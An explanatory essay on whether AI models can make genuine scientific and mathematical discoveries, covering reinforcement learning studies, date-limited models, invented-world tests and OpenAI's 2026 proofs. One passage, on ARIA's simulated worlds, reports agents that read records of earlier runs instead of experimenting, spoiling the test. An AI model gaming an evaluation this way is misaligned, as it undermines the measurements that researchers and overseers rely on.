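Researchers can also teach a model specific skills themselves, so they know what it could do before reinforcement learning. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used functions that change strings of letters. For example, if f reverses a string and g adds an x to the end, applying f to "cat" gives "tac", and applying g to that gives "tacx". The model first learned to predict what each function does on its own. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct answers to problems that combined two functions.

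After this training, the model could work out combinations it had not practised, including chains of more than two functions. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data produced none of these results. In an accompanying post, Yuan and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning on single functions wasn't enough either. They argue that crossings appear mainly on tasks where the base model already does well given many attempts, and where a new skill would therefore be hard to see.

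Similar gains appear in less artificial settings. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports on models trained on pairs of problems in which the second needs the answer to the first. After this training, models with 4 billion weights scored 69.4 per cent on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3 per cent after training on single problems. With 30 billion weights, the scores were 78.4 and 58.5 per cent. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) uses a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to solve larger puzzles and to build expressions with shapes they had not seen in training, though some shapes remained difficult.

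Other experiments found no such ability. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning, models often scored above 69 per cent on each of two mathematical skills but usually failed problems that needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero in most cases when a problem needed a different strategy from those in training. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's skill from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if the model had first seen worked examples of two-part problems. Without those examples, it made no progress, even though it could do every part separately.

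These results are easier to reconcile if the outcome depends on how often the model solves a combined problem before reinforcement learning begins. Suppose a problem has four steps, and the model does each step correctly with probability 0.9 but chains them together in only one of every thousand attempts. Its chance of success is about 0.9⁴ × 0.001, or 1 in 1,500, and the chance of any success in a group of eight attempts is about 0.5 per cent. Nearly every group then contains only failures. All the rewards in such a group equal the average, so there is nothing to reinforce, and training on many more of these groups uses a lot of compute for very little progress.

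In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), reinforcement learning alone left accuracy on chains of four string functions below 3 per cent, even after 80 million tokens of training. After a warm-up on combined examples, accuracy was already about 40 per cent, and reinforcement learning raised it to about 50 per cent. On a simpler set of functions, accuracy rose from about 48 to 61 per cent. The warm-up produced most of the gain, and reinforcement learning failed without it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

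Learning to combine skills is a real gain, because people have written down only a few of the possible combinations, and some of the others will lead to new results. But Yuan and colleagues' model learned every function before it learned to combine them, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning can supply a missing concept. Li and colleagues' model, trained without mathematics above Grade 5, provides the closest evidence on that point. Reinforcement learning on harder questions helped it only a little.

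### What carries over to the leading models

AI companies don't publish full details of how they train their best models, and most published comparisons cover models with no more than 32 billion weights. But a model of any size that rarely solves a problem is more likely to solve it at least once if it gets many attempts, so a higher score on a single attempt doesn't by itself show that a leading model has gained a new ability. Any method that learns only from the rewards for a model's own attempts also needs the model to succeed a first time before it can reinforce that success.

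Companies can obtain that first success in several ways, such as starting with easier problems, giving hints, rewarding partial progress or allowing thousands of attempts. How well these methods work at scale is unknown. In Yang's comparison, two released models whose training included hints gained at most 1.8 percentage points from newly solved problems, but both models were small. The finding that practice with combinations helps is more likely to hold at scale, since it held for all four model sizes in *Composition-RL*.

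The amount of narrowing probably doesn't carry over to the leading models, which train for far longer on far more varied tasks. Even in one small model, it varied with the training algorithm and the number of steps. A stronger base model will also occasionally solve harder problems, which gives reinforcement learning more correct answers to reinforce. If a company trains its next base model on the best answers from its previous model, the new base model no longer reflects human text alone. Repeating this could extend what the models can do, as it did for AlphaGo Zero, or it could pass on a narrower range of answers each time.

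Discoveries by models trained with reinforcement learning show what the whole system can do, but not how much the reinforcement learning contributed. A company could find out more by giving its base model thousands of attempts at each of the same problems and checking the reasoning as well as the answers.

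## Whether a model can rediscover science missing from its training text

When a leading model solves an open problem, people outside the company that built it usually can't check whether its training data already contained the main idea. Researchers can avoid this difficulty with a date-limited model, which they train only on text written before a chosen year. They then test whether it can work out something that scientists discovered later.

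### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis's test, the best known of this kind, requires an AI system that knows only what people knew by 1911 to come up with general relativity. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he proposed it at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 as a test of artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

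The choice of year makes the test easier than it sounds, because Einstein had already published the equivalence principle. If the training text includes 1911 itself, it also contains Einstein's first estimate of how far the Sun bends passing starlight. For light that just grazes the Sun, his reasoning at the time gives an angle of

2GM/(c²R) ≈ 0.87 seconds of arc,

where G is the gravitational constant, c is the speed of light, and M and R are the Sun's mass and radius. The finished theory gives twice that, about 1.75, because it also allows for the curvature of space. Examiners could therefore ask for this number. A model that answered 0.87 would have understood the physics of 1911 without going beyond it.

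David Benrimoh, David Harel and three colleagues published a more detailed version of the test in May 2026. A committee of experts picks a historical breakthrough that the system's developers don't know in advance, and gathers the knowledge that was available before it. The system trains on this material and can consult it during the test. The examiners then tell the system which problems scientists of the time were trying to solve.

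Another team of experts acts as the system's research assistants. The team supplies the result of any requested experiment that scientists of the period could have done. If they couldn't have done it, the system can design its own approach, and the team must have it carried out. This partly answers Gopnik's objection, because the system can test its ideas against experimental results. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better. The test ends as soon as the system presents a wrong answer as correct, so it can't pass by submitting thousands of guesses.

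Benrimoh and his colleagues don't specify how long a system may run or how many breakthroughs it must reproduce. *The Einstein Test* (2025), an earlier version of the proposal, treats success as a strong sign of superintelligence, since the machine would be at least as creative as some of the greatest minds in history. But one success would be weak evidence of superintelligence, because a system might reproduce special relativity and fail to reproduce the theory of natural selection.

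### A model that stops before 1900

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, has made the most direct attempt so far. According to *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), he trained Machina Mirabilis, a model with 3.29 billion weights, on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He wanted to see whether it could produce quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. He gave it observations that physicists could already make, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, which is much like the sealed-box one.

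The journalist 张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* that the model mostly failed. It wrote plausible sentences in the style of old physics texts but showed little grasp of how the phenomena were connected. Its best answer was that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta.

That answer is less impressive than it seems. Newton had argued that light consists of particles, so the idea of light in separate pieces was probably in the training text. Einstein's explanation of 1905 was much more specific. It says that light of frequency ν delivers energy in amounts of hν, and that an electron leaves the metal with at most

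E = hν − W,

where W is the energy it needs to escape. Ultraviolet light with a frequency of 10¹⁵ cycles a second delivers about 4.1 electronvolts at a time. If W is 2.3 electronvolts, roughly the value for sodium, no electron leaves with more than about 1.8, however bright the light is. Brighter light releases more electrons, not faster ones. "Separate pulses" doesn't imply any of this, and a reader who already knows about quanta can easily see more in the phrase than the model put there.

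Telling a model about the lift gives it much of the central idea of general relativity, so a success would have counted for less. A failure despite such a large hint is stronger evidence against the model's ability, though it is hard to know how much to expect from a model this small.

### What talkie can and cannot do

Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained a larger date-limited model, talkie, with 13 billion weights. According to *Introducing talkie*, its training data is 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. General relativity is already in that text, so talkie can't take Hassabis's test. Levine and colleagues suggest testing such models on later advances, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

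Their published results concern the easier question of whether a model that has never read about digital computers can learn to program. They trained pairs of models of various sizes, with one model in each pair trained on old text and the other on modern web pages. Each model saw a few example Python functions, then had 100 attempts at each problem in a standard test. The models trained on web pages, which include code, did far better. The models trained on old text improved slowly as they got larger, but every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples.

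In this test, as in Byrnes's linear algebra experiment, a model has to learn an unfamiliar system from its input, and the result so far is roughly what he would expect. Some successes may also be luck, since the model had 100 attempts at a one-line program. The function that decodes a message by subtracting five is harder to attribute to luck, because writing it required working out that decoding reverses encoding.

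Levine and colleagues also built a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design and amount of training computation, but trained on web pages. Talkie did worse on standard tests, but the gap shrank by about half when the researchers removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two models were similar in basic language understanding and in handling numbers. Missing modern facts therefore explain only part of talkie's weakness, and the researchers suspect that errors in the scanned text and the range of subjects it covers also contribute.

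Talkie is weak even on questions about the past. *Chronologic* (2026), which measures how well models represent earlier periods, gives talkie's chat version 22.6 for knowledge, compared with 98.2 for the modern Gemini 3.7 Flash. Talkie's base version scored higher than every other model when the test measured only the probability each model assigned to the authentic answers. It had apparently learned the style of its period much better than the facts.

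### Too little text, and some of it too new

All the date-limited models have small libraries by current standards. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents Polish models trained on 3.1 billion words from before 1918, gives the figures for two of the others:

| Model | Text ends | Weights | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machina Mirabilis | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion |
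| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, depending on version | 4 billion | 80 billion |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion |

Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Nobody would expect a model that capable to invent general relativity, even if it were trained on modern text. An earlier cutoff leaves less text to train on, and only a small part of it is about physics.

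Scanning errors make the shortage worse. In controlled experiments, models trained on pages transcribed by ordinary software performed only 30 per cent as well as models trained with the same amount of computation on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Newer transcription software based on language models makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts.

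Later knowledge also gets into the training text when a library records the wrong date for a book or a modern editor adds an introduction to an old one. The makers of talkie filtered their text for anachronisms, yet an earlier version with seven billion weights could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-weight version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

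Modern knowledge can also leak in when a base model is turned into a chatbot. The researchers made talkie's first training conversations from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. A modern judge may score an answer higher because it resembles something discovered after 1930, which would give talkie a hint that isn't in any document. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period, and they hope eventually to use their own old-text models as judges.

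A model should be worse at predicting text about events after its cutoff than text about earlier ones, and researchers sometimes use this to check whether a model contains later knowledge. They measure the number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of a text, which is higher when the model gives the text a lower probability. In *A Language Model from 1913*, talkie's base version needs 1.138 bits per byte for text from before its cutoff and 1.605 for later text, a rise of 41 per cent. Machina Mirabilis shows a rise of 40 per cent. Talkie certainly contains later knowledge, so a rise of this size can't show that a model is free of it.

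*Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, gives another reason for caution. The researchers tested how well language models predicted the text of year-by-year histories covering events before and after 1840. Predictions were worse for the later events even in models whose training text didn't end at 1840, including one trained on a collection that contained the test history.

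Leaks will probably matter more as date-limited models improve. A small model may learn nothing from one misdated page about curved space, but a model good enough to have a chance of rediscovering general relativity could probably learn a lot from it.

Another design would train the model on modern text with everything about general relativity removed. This would solve the shortage of text, but the theory has left traces throughout astronomy, mathematics and satellite navigation. Modern physics would also make the task easier. As Balani and Panda point out, Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory and treating gravity as a force carried by a massless particle. Quantum field theory didn't exist in 1911, so a model that derived the equations his way wouldn't show that it could have done what Einstein did.

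### Hints in the question

Examiners know what was later discovered, and they find it hard to keep that knowledge out of their questions. Benrimoh and his colleagues warn against a "guiding hand" that draws attention to facts whose importance became clear only later. But one of their own examples of initial guidance is to ask the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Special relativity predicts this effect, and nobody measured it until the 1930s. A physicist in 1904 wasn't trying to explain it, so the question would give away part of the answer.

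Even a neutral list of observations contains a hint, because someone chose which ones to include. Physicists in 1900 had plenty of unexplained results, and many turned out to be errors or minor effects. A model given only the photoelectric effect and a few other famous puzzles doesn't have to work out which results matter.

Researchers have also tried to hide the answer from ordinary modern models. In *AInstein*, the computer scientists Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) first proposed rewriting landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms, but their main study used 1,214 recent machine-learning papers instead. One language model turned each paper's abstract into a problem statement that left out the solution. Another proposed a solution and revised it in response to criticism from other models. The models' training data ended before the papers' submission deadline, although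 some of the papers may have circulated earlier as preprints.

The models produced a feasible and complete proposal for more than 70 per cent of the problems, but matched the published solution less than 19 per cent of the time. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the models were solving the problems, since recall would have led them to the published solutions. In a separate blind comparison on newer papers, 20 researchers judged whether the models' proposals or the published solutions solved the problem better. When they had a preference, they chose the models' proposals 73.5 per cent of the time.

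These figures measure how good the proposals looked on paper. Nobody had to run the proposed methods, whereas the methods in the published papers had to work. In the main study, the judge was one of the models that had written proposals. The models did badly when a solution needed an idea from a distant field, and using such ideas is closer to what Einstein did than most machine learning research is.

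Removing names may not hide a famous discovery either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a model with 20 billion weights had to choose which of two rival explanations reinterpreted what scientists already knew. Three of the five cases were historical, such as relativity against Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the aether, and the researchers made up the other two. The model chose correctly in 87 per cent of trials when the cases kept their names. When the researchers replaced every name and symbol, it chose correctly in 48 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

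Relativity was the exception, and the model got it right every time. The expression 1/√(1 − v²) appears throughout special relativity and is recognizable whatever letter stands for speed. Excluding relativity, the model was right in only 17 of the 48 trials with disguised names. Memory may not explain all of the difference, though, because the model also scored 83 per cent on the two made-up cases when they had meaningful names. The words themselves may have helped it reason.

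### Worlds with invented laws

Researchers can avoid both remembered answers and leaks into the training text by inventing the scientific laws themselves. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), the British research-funding agency ARIA describes an experiment of this kind. Its staff built five simulated worlds, based loosely on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world has about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth, and three to six instruments for making changes or taking measurements.

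The agent, Albert, consists of several copies of a language model, each with a different job. One explores the world, and another proposes hypotheses and experiments to test them. A third chooses which hypothesis to test and decides when to stop, while a fourth runs the experiments. If the record grows too long, a fifth condenses it. Albert has up to 24 hours to submit a theory.

With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the causal world. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every rule in the causal world but only two in chemistry. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in ecology, genetics or physics, and those worlds included some rules that no model found. Scores had risen a good deal over the previous six months.

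The scoring overstates the models' ability. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and kept the best run. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of finding every rule in one run, it has a 66 per cent chance of doing so at least once in three. ARIA also didn't penalise wrong rules, so a theory with four true rules and ten false ones would score the same as one with only the four true rules, even though a scientist would need to know which were false.

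Still, these rules were in no textbook, and the agents found many of them by experiment. This is further evidence against Gopnik's view that text-trained models can't discover how an unfamiliar world works. It is weaker evidence that models can form new concepts. ARIA keeps the rules secret to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't tell whether finding any of the rules required an idea the models didn't already have.

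In early runs, some agents tried to read the records of previous attempts instead of doing their own experiments. This spoiled the test, so the staff blocked access to the records. In a second experiment, agents mixed 40 compounds to make the best material with as few experiments as possible. Some agents could pass general advice, but not exact answers, from one run to the next, but this helped surprisingly little.

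*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* also uses simulations, and examines induction, formulation, prediction and review separately. PhysGym, a set of 97 interactive simulated problems described in *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), varies how much a model knows beforehand to show how much its success depends on that knowledge.

A model can also predict a simulated world well without finding its laws. 张 reports an experiment in which the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues gave an AI model of orbits many imaginary solar systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something useful, but it produced different laws of gravity for different systems, all of them wrong. Training rewards a patchwork of rules nearly as much as Newton's law if the patchwork predicts nearly as well.

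### What success and failure would show

In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, the physicists Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) sort discoveries in physics into three categories. Category A covers new solutions and predictions, and category B covers new equations and laws, such as Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Category C, which roughly corresponds to new concepts, covers new principles or mathematical frameworks, such as calculus and general relativity. As of July 2026, the physicists knew of AI discoveries in A and B but none in C.

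Like Byrnes, Shalyt and colleagues think the harder task is judging which ideas are worth the effort, and they don't see a lack of creativity as the obstacle. They add that the best physicists rarely write down how they make these judgments, so models have little text to learn from. Like Wolf, they also blame training that favours the expected answer. Einstein worked on relativity for a decade, and no published test gives a model anything close to that long to work on one idea.

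Nearly every human would fail the Einstein test too. Thousands of physicists could read the same papers as Einstein. The mathematician David Hilbert arrived at similar equations in November 1915, but he had heard Einstein lecture on the unfinished theory that summer. If one physicist in 10,000 could have found the theory alone, a group of 100 would have had about a 1 per cent chance of including such a person. So a model that fails may still be as inventive as most scientists. Discoveries that several people made independently, such as natural selection, would make a fairer test.

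A model's failure to rediscover general relativity would be much stronger evidence if the model first passed easier tests. Examiners could check that it can reproduce difficult derivations from its own period, and that a separate copy can use general relativity after reading a textbook on it. If the model and its copy passed these tests, but the model never came close to the theory after many long attempts, this would support Zahavy and Wolf. No date-limited model yet comes close to that standard, so the failures so far are weak evidence for any of the competing views.

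Success without leaks or hints would be much easier to interpret. A model trained only on text has no physical experience, so if one with a cutoff before 1907 reached the equivalence principle, Zahavy's claim that the jump needs such experience would be wrong. Success with Hassabis's cutoff of 1911 would show only that a model can develop a principle that someone else has supplied, which Zahavy already considers plausible.

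Shalyt and colleagues add that AI systems might rediscover old science and succeed in artificial worlds but still fail to find comparable theories in physics today. That would suggest they failed at least partly because the remaining theories are too complicated to find or impossible to test with present equipment.

A single success would be weaker evidence against Byrnes's view than against Zahavy's, because Byrnes mainly doubts that a model can keep building on its own new concepts. After Einstein published his equations, Karl Schwarzschild found an exact solution within weeks, and physicists later used it to understand black holes. Examiners could test whether a successful model gets that far when it continues with only its own theory and notes.

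## What AI systems have discovered and how new it is

Models trained only on text from before a chosen date are still too weak to discover much, so the best evidence comes from leading models working on problems that nobody had solved. A model can't have read the answer to such a problem, although it may have read every idea that the answer needs. Most results so far are in mathematics, where a proof is either right or wrong. Even there, it can be hard to tell how much of a correct proof is new.

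### The challenge of 2025

In early 2025 the AI researcher Cole Wyeth asked on the forum LessWrong whether language models had produced any novel insights. In June the research organisation RAND published a commentary raising a similar challenge. Models had read almost everything, so it seemed odd that they hadn't noticed anything important that people had missed.

People have made discoveries just by reading widely. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson connected two sets of medical papers. Some reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, and others reported unusually thick blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which makes fingers go cold and numb. Swanson suggested treating the syndrome with fish oil, and a small trial later gave the idea some support. In early 2025 it was hard to name a comparable connection that a chatbot had made on its own.

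OpenAI's first claim to a new mathematical result was wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at the company, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problems came from a website run by Thomas Bloom, who lists a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had only found published solutions that Bloom had missed. The literature search was useful, but the mathematics was not new.

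Later events have made the challenge outdated. Even when Wyeth asked his question, there was arguably one result that answered it, depending on how much of that result one credits to the language model.

### Proposing programs and scoring them

That result came from FunSearch, a system that Google DeepMind described in December 2023. The result concerns lists of n numbers, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. A *cap set* is a collection of such lists in which no three add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For n = 2, the lists (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) form a cap set. Adding (2, 2) would break this rule, because (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) add up to (3, 3). Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be for each n.

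For n = 8 there are 6,561 lists, far too many to try every collection of them. The researchers wrote a short program that considers the lists in order of priority and adds each one unless it would break the rule. The language model wrote only the function that sets the priorities. FunSearch showed it two of the better functions found so far, and the model wrote a new one. A scoring program then ran the new function and measured the resulting cap set. FunSearch stored the functions that worked and repeated the process, on the order of a million times. It found a cap set of 512 lists, while the largest known before had 496.

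AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, works in a similar way but uses stronger models and can rewrite whole programs. One of its results concerns the matrix multiplication that Cayley defined. The usual way to multiply a pair of two-by-two matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way that takes seven. A four-by-four matrix is a two-by-two arrangement of two-by-two blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. AlphaEvolve's models improved a search program, which then found a way to do it with 48, using complex numbers.

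Both systems resemble the students who made a wheel faster without understanding it better. People chose the problem and wrote the scorer, which ranked slightly better attempts above slightly worse ones. Finding one cap set took about a million proposals, so much of the success was due to the scorer. But random changes to a program usually break it, so the model contributed much more than Goedecke's random number generator would have.

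### The unit-distance proof and the Navier–Stokes dispute

Finding a proof this way is harder because a partial proof has no obvious score. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that leading mathematicians took seriously. It concerned Erdős's 1946 question of how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square give four such pairs. For large n, points in a suitable square grid give slightly more than n pairs, and most mathematicians believed that no arrangement could do much better.

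The model found an infinite family of arrangements in which the number of pairs grows at least as fast as n^(1+δ), where δ is a fixed positive number. OpenAI says that the idea came from algebraic number theory, that outside mathematicians checked the proof, and that the company had not trained the model specifically for mathematics. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Timothy Gowers of Cambridge judged that no earlier AI proof had come close to the standard of a top journal. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten more results that the company published in August.

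On 8 September OpenAI claimed a much more famous result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Whether their solutions always stay well behaved is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. OpenAI said that its model found a counterexample in about 88 hours and that formalising and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The physicist Matt Strassler, whose post appears in the blog collection Planet Musings (2026), notes that some people dispute whether the counterexample's assumptions satisfy the terms of the prize.

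The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on the problem themselves. They alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data, used their ideas, and then spent about $15 million worth of computing power finding a solution. OpenAI denies this, the mathematician Melissa Lee writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). The company says it tried the Millennium problems only after hearing that its rival Anthropic had solved at least one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

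Outsiders can't settle the dispute without records of what the model had read and what its instructions contained. The proof is less original if its main idea came from unpublished human work, because the model would then have finished an approach that someone else had started instead of developing all of it. A proof checker can't show where the idea came from, because it only tests whether the argument is correct.

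### Results on 372 problems in one day

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on the website GitHub. They fall into 372 families, each of which may include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, published a breakdown of the release:

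| | |
|---|---|
| Problems posed to the model | about 4,000 |
| Families of results | 372 |
| Claimed as full solutions | 63% |
| Claimed as solutions of special cases | 27% |
| Families with a complete Lean proof | 42% |
| Results that are counterexamples | 78 (21%) |
| Manuscripts withdrawn | 3 |
| Manuscripts repaired | 14 |
| Average computing per result | about 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro |

The 372 families correspond to about 9 per cent of the problems posed, but this isn't a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI has not said which problems the model failed to solve. Andrew Sutherland of MIT argues that open science requires publishing the failures too, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA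 entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports.

Sources also differ on how many results have a computer-checked proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives 127 problems, or 34 per cent. OpenAI said it would keep adding Lean proofs after the release, which may explain the difference.

OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one agent responding to one prompt, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Leech and colleagues put the cost of an average result very roughly between 100 and 1,000 dollars. The Navier–Stokes effort instead used a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger thezvi (2026)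 quotes a line of the prompt that told the model to present a full solution even if the problem was "open".

If OpenAI's description is accurate, in most cases nobody steered the model towards the right idea, and no scorer picked the best of a million proposals. The description leaves unclear whether the model had one attempt at each problem or many separate ones. OpenAI has published the prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten proofs. Sutherland advises treating the claim as unverified until the company releases the model and others can repeat the results.

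About four-fifths of the results are not counterexamples, so a search for odd examples can't account for most of the release. A computer can sometimes refute a general claim by trying a huge number of cases until it finds one counterexample, but a general proof has to cover every case.

It isn't clear who chose all the problems. Some were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked, according to Infobae. If the mathematicians are right, this would be some evidence against the claim by Farrell and colleagues that language models can't set themselves new goals.

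### Primes and the zeta function

The result that impressed mathematicians most concerns the Riemann zeta function. For any number s greater than 1,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …,

and the same function equals the product of 1/(1 − p^(−s)) over all the prime numbers p. It therefore contains information about the primes. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers and study its zeros, the values of s at which it equals 0. The zeros that matter lie in a strip where the real part of s is between 0 and 1.

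A standard formula estimates how many primes are below x. Each zero with real part β adds an error of about x^β to the estimate, so zeros near the right edge of the strip would allow the primes to be distributed very irregularly. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero in the strip has real part ½. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a region along each edge that gets thinner further up the strip, so they could not rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1.

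The model's 199-page paper proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The zeros are symmetrical about ½, so none has a real part below 1/8 either. For example, there are about 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes below 10⁸⁰, and the theorem limits the error in predicting that number to about 10⁷⁰. The Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about 10⁴⁰ (ignoring factors that grow more slowly). Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a human who did this would win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics (The Straits Times, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, 2026).

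The idea behind the proof seems to combine older ones. The paper proves a new sieve, which is a method for estimating how many numbers remain after removing the multiples of certain primes. But according to Leech and colleagues, the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Any specialist could have read about both methods in the literature. The mathematician Frank Calegari said nobody had imagined proving such a strong result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. So experts may have missed the combination partly because they didn't think it was worth looking for.

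This is among the most secure results in the release. Its formal statement takes only nine lines and uses the standard definition of the zeta function from Lean's library, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check. It is also one of the least typical results. OpenAI says it did not come from the usual procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it needed far more than three hours of computing. People also edited the paper to make it easier to read. The zeta result therefore shows what the model can help to produce, but not that it can make such a discovery from one prompt with little computing.

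### What a computer-checked proof leaves open

A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One contained a sign error that invalidated a central argument, and the other two relied on it, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). None had a Lean proof. Lean would have caught the mistake, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before.

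Lean can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original question. In its main library, for example, dividing 1 by 0 gives 0, so a careless translation can be true for reasons unrelated to the problem. Someone who understands the subject has to compare the two versions. When Leech and colleagues wrote their account, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems.

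A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't match the paper published with it (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, mathematicians spent weeks trying to follow an argument that the computer had not checked.

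People can also confirm a result without understanding why it is true. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies physicists' account of three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Five physicists chosen by the company checked that the Lean statement matched the problem, and on 10 November they accepted the result. The formal proof has about a million lines. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, OpenAI had still not released the 1,147-page version in ordinary language, which the physicists don't claim to understand fully. In *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), Peter Woit of Columbia University complained that the original announcement didn't make clear what the company meant by "existence".

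More than half of the October results had no Lean proof when OpenAI released them. Sutherland worries mainly about these. He expects most of the release to be correct or repairable but says some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof. Experts will probably need years to check the rest.

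### Where the ideas came from

An expert can sometimes trace a model's proof to its sources. The computer scientist Yuen did this for one of OpenAI's August results in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. The result concerns games in which two players who can't talk to each other answer a referee's questions. If even the best players sometimes lose a single round, they should very rarely win all n rounds played at once. This is surprisingly hard to prove when the players share entangled quantum particles, which let them coordinate their answers in ways that ordinary objects don't.

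In 2016 Yuen proved that the players' chance of winning all n rounds falls at least as fast as some inverse power of n. OpenAI's proof shows that it falls exponentially. For example, at 10,000 rounds, 1/n is one in 10,000, while 0.99^n is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

Yuen writes that the new proof starts where his paper stopped. It gets past the limits of his approach by using techniques that specialists in other fields probably already knew collectively. About a month earlier, he had tried the problem with an older model, GPT-5.5, and made little progress. The proof resembles the skill generalization that Abreu and colleagues described, but here the model also had to work out which techniques from other fields would help with an unsolved problem.

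In a similar case described by Scientific American, the key step in a result by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". The magazine attributes such successes to superhuman patience in fitting pieces together rather than to any profound leap.

The Yang–Mills proof also follows an approach that a person had laid out, using techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated. He thinks ten people like Balaban could have finished it by the 1990s. If so, the model mainly supplied labour, though very few people could have done the same work.

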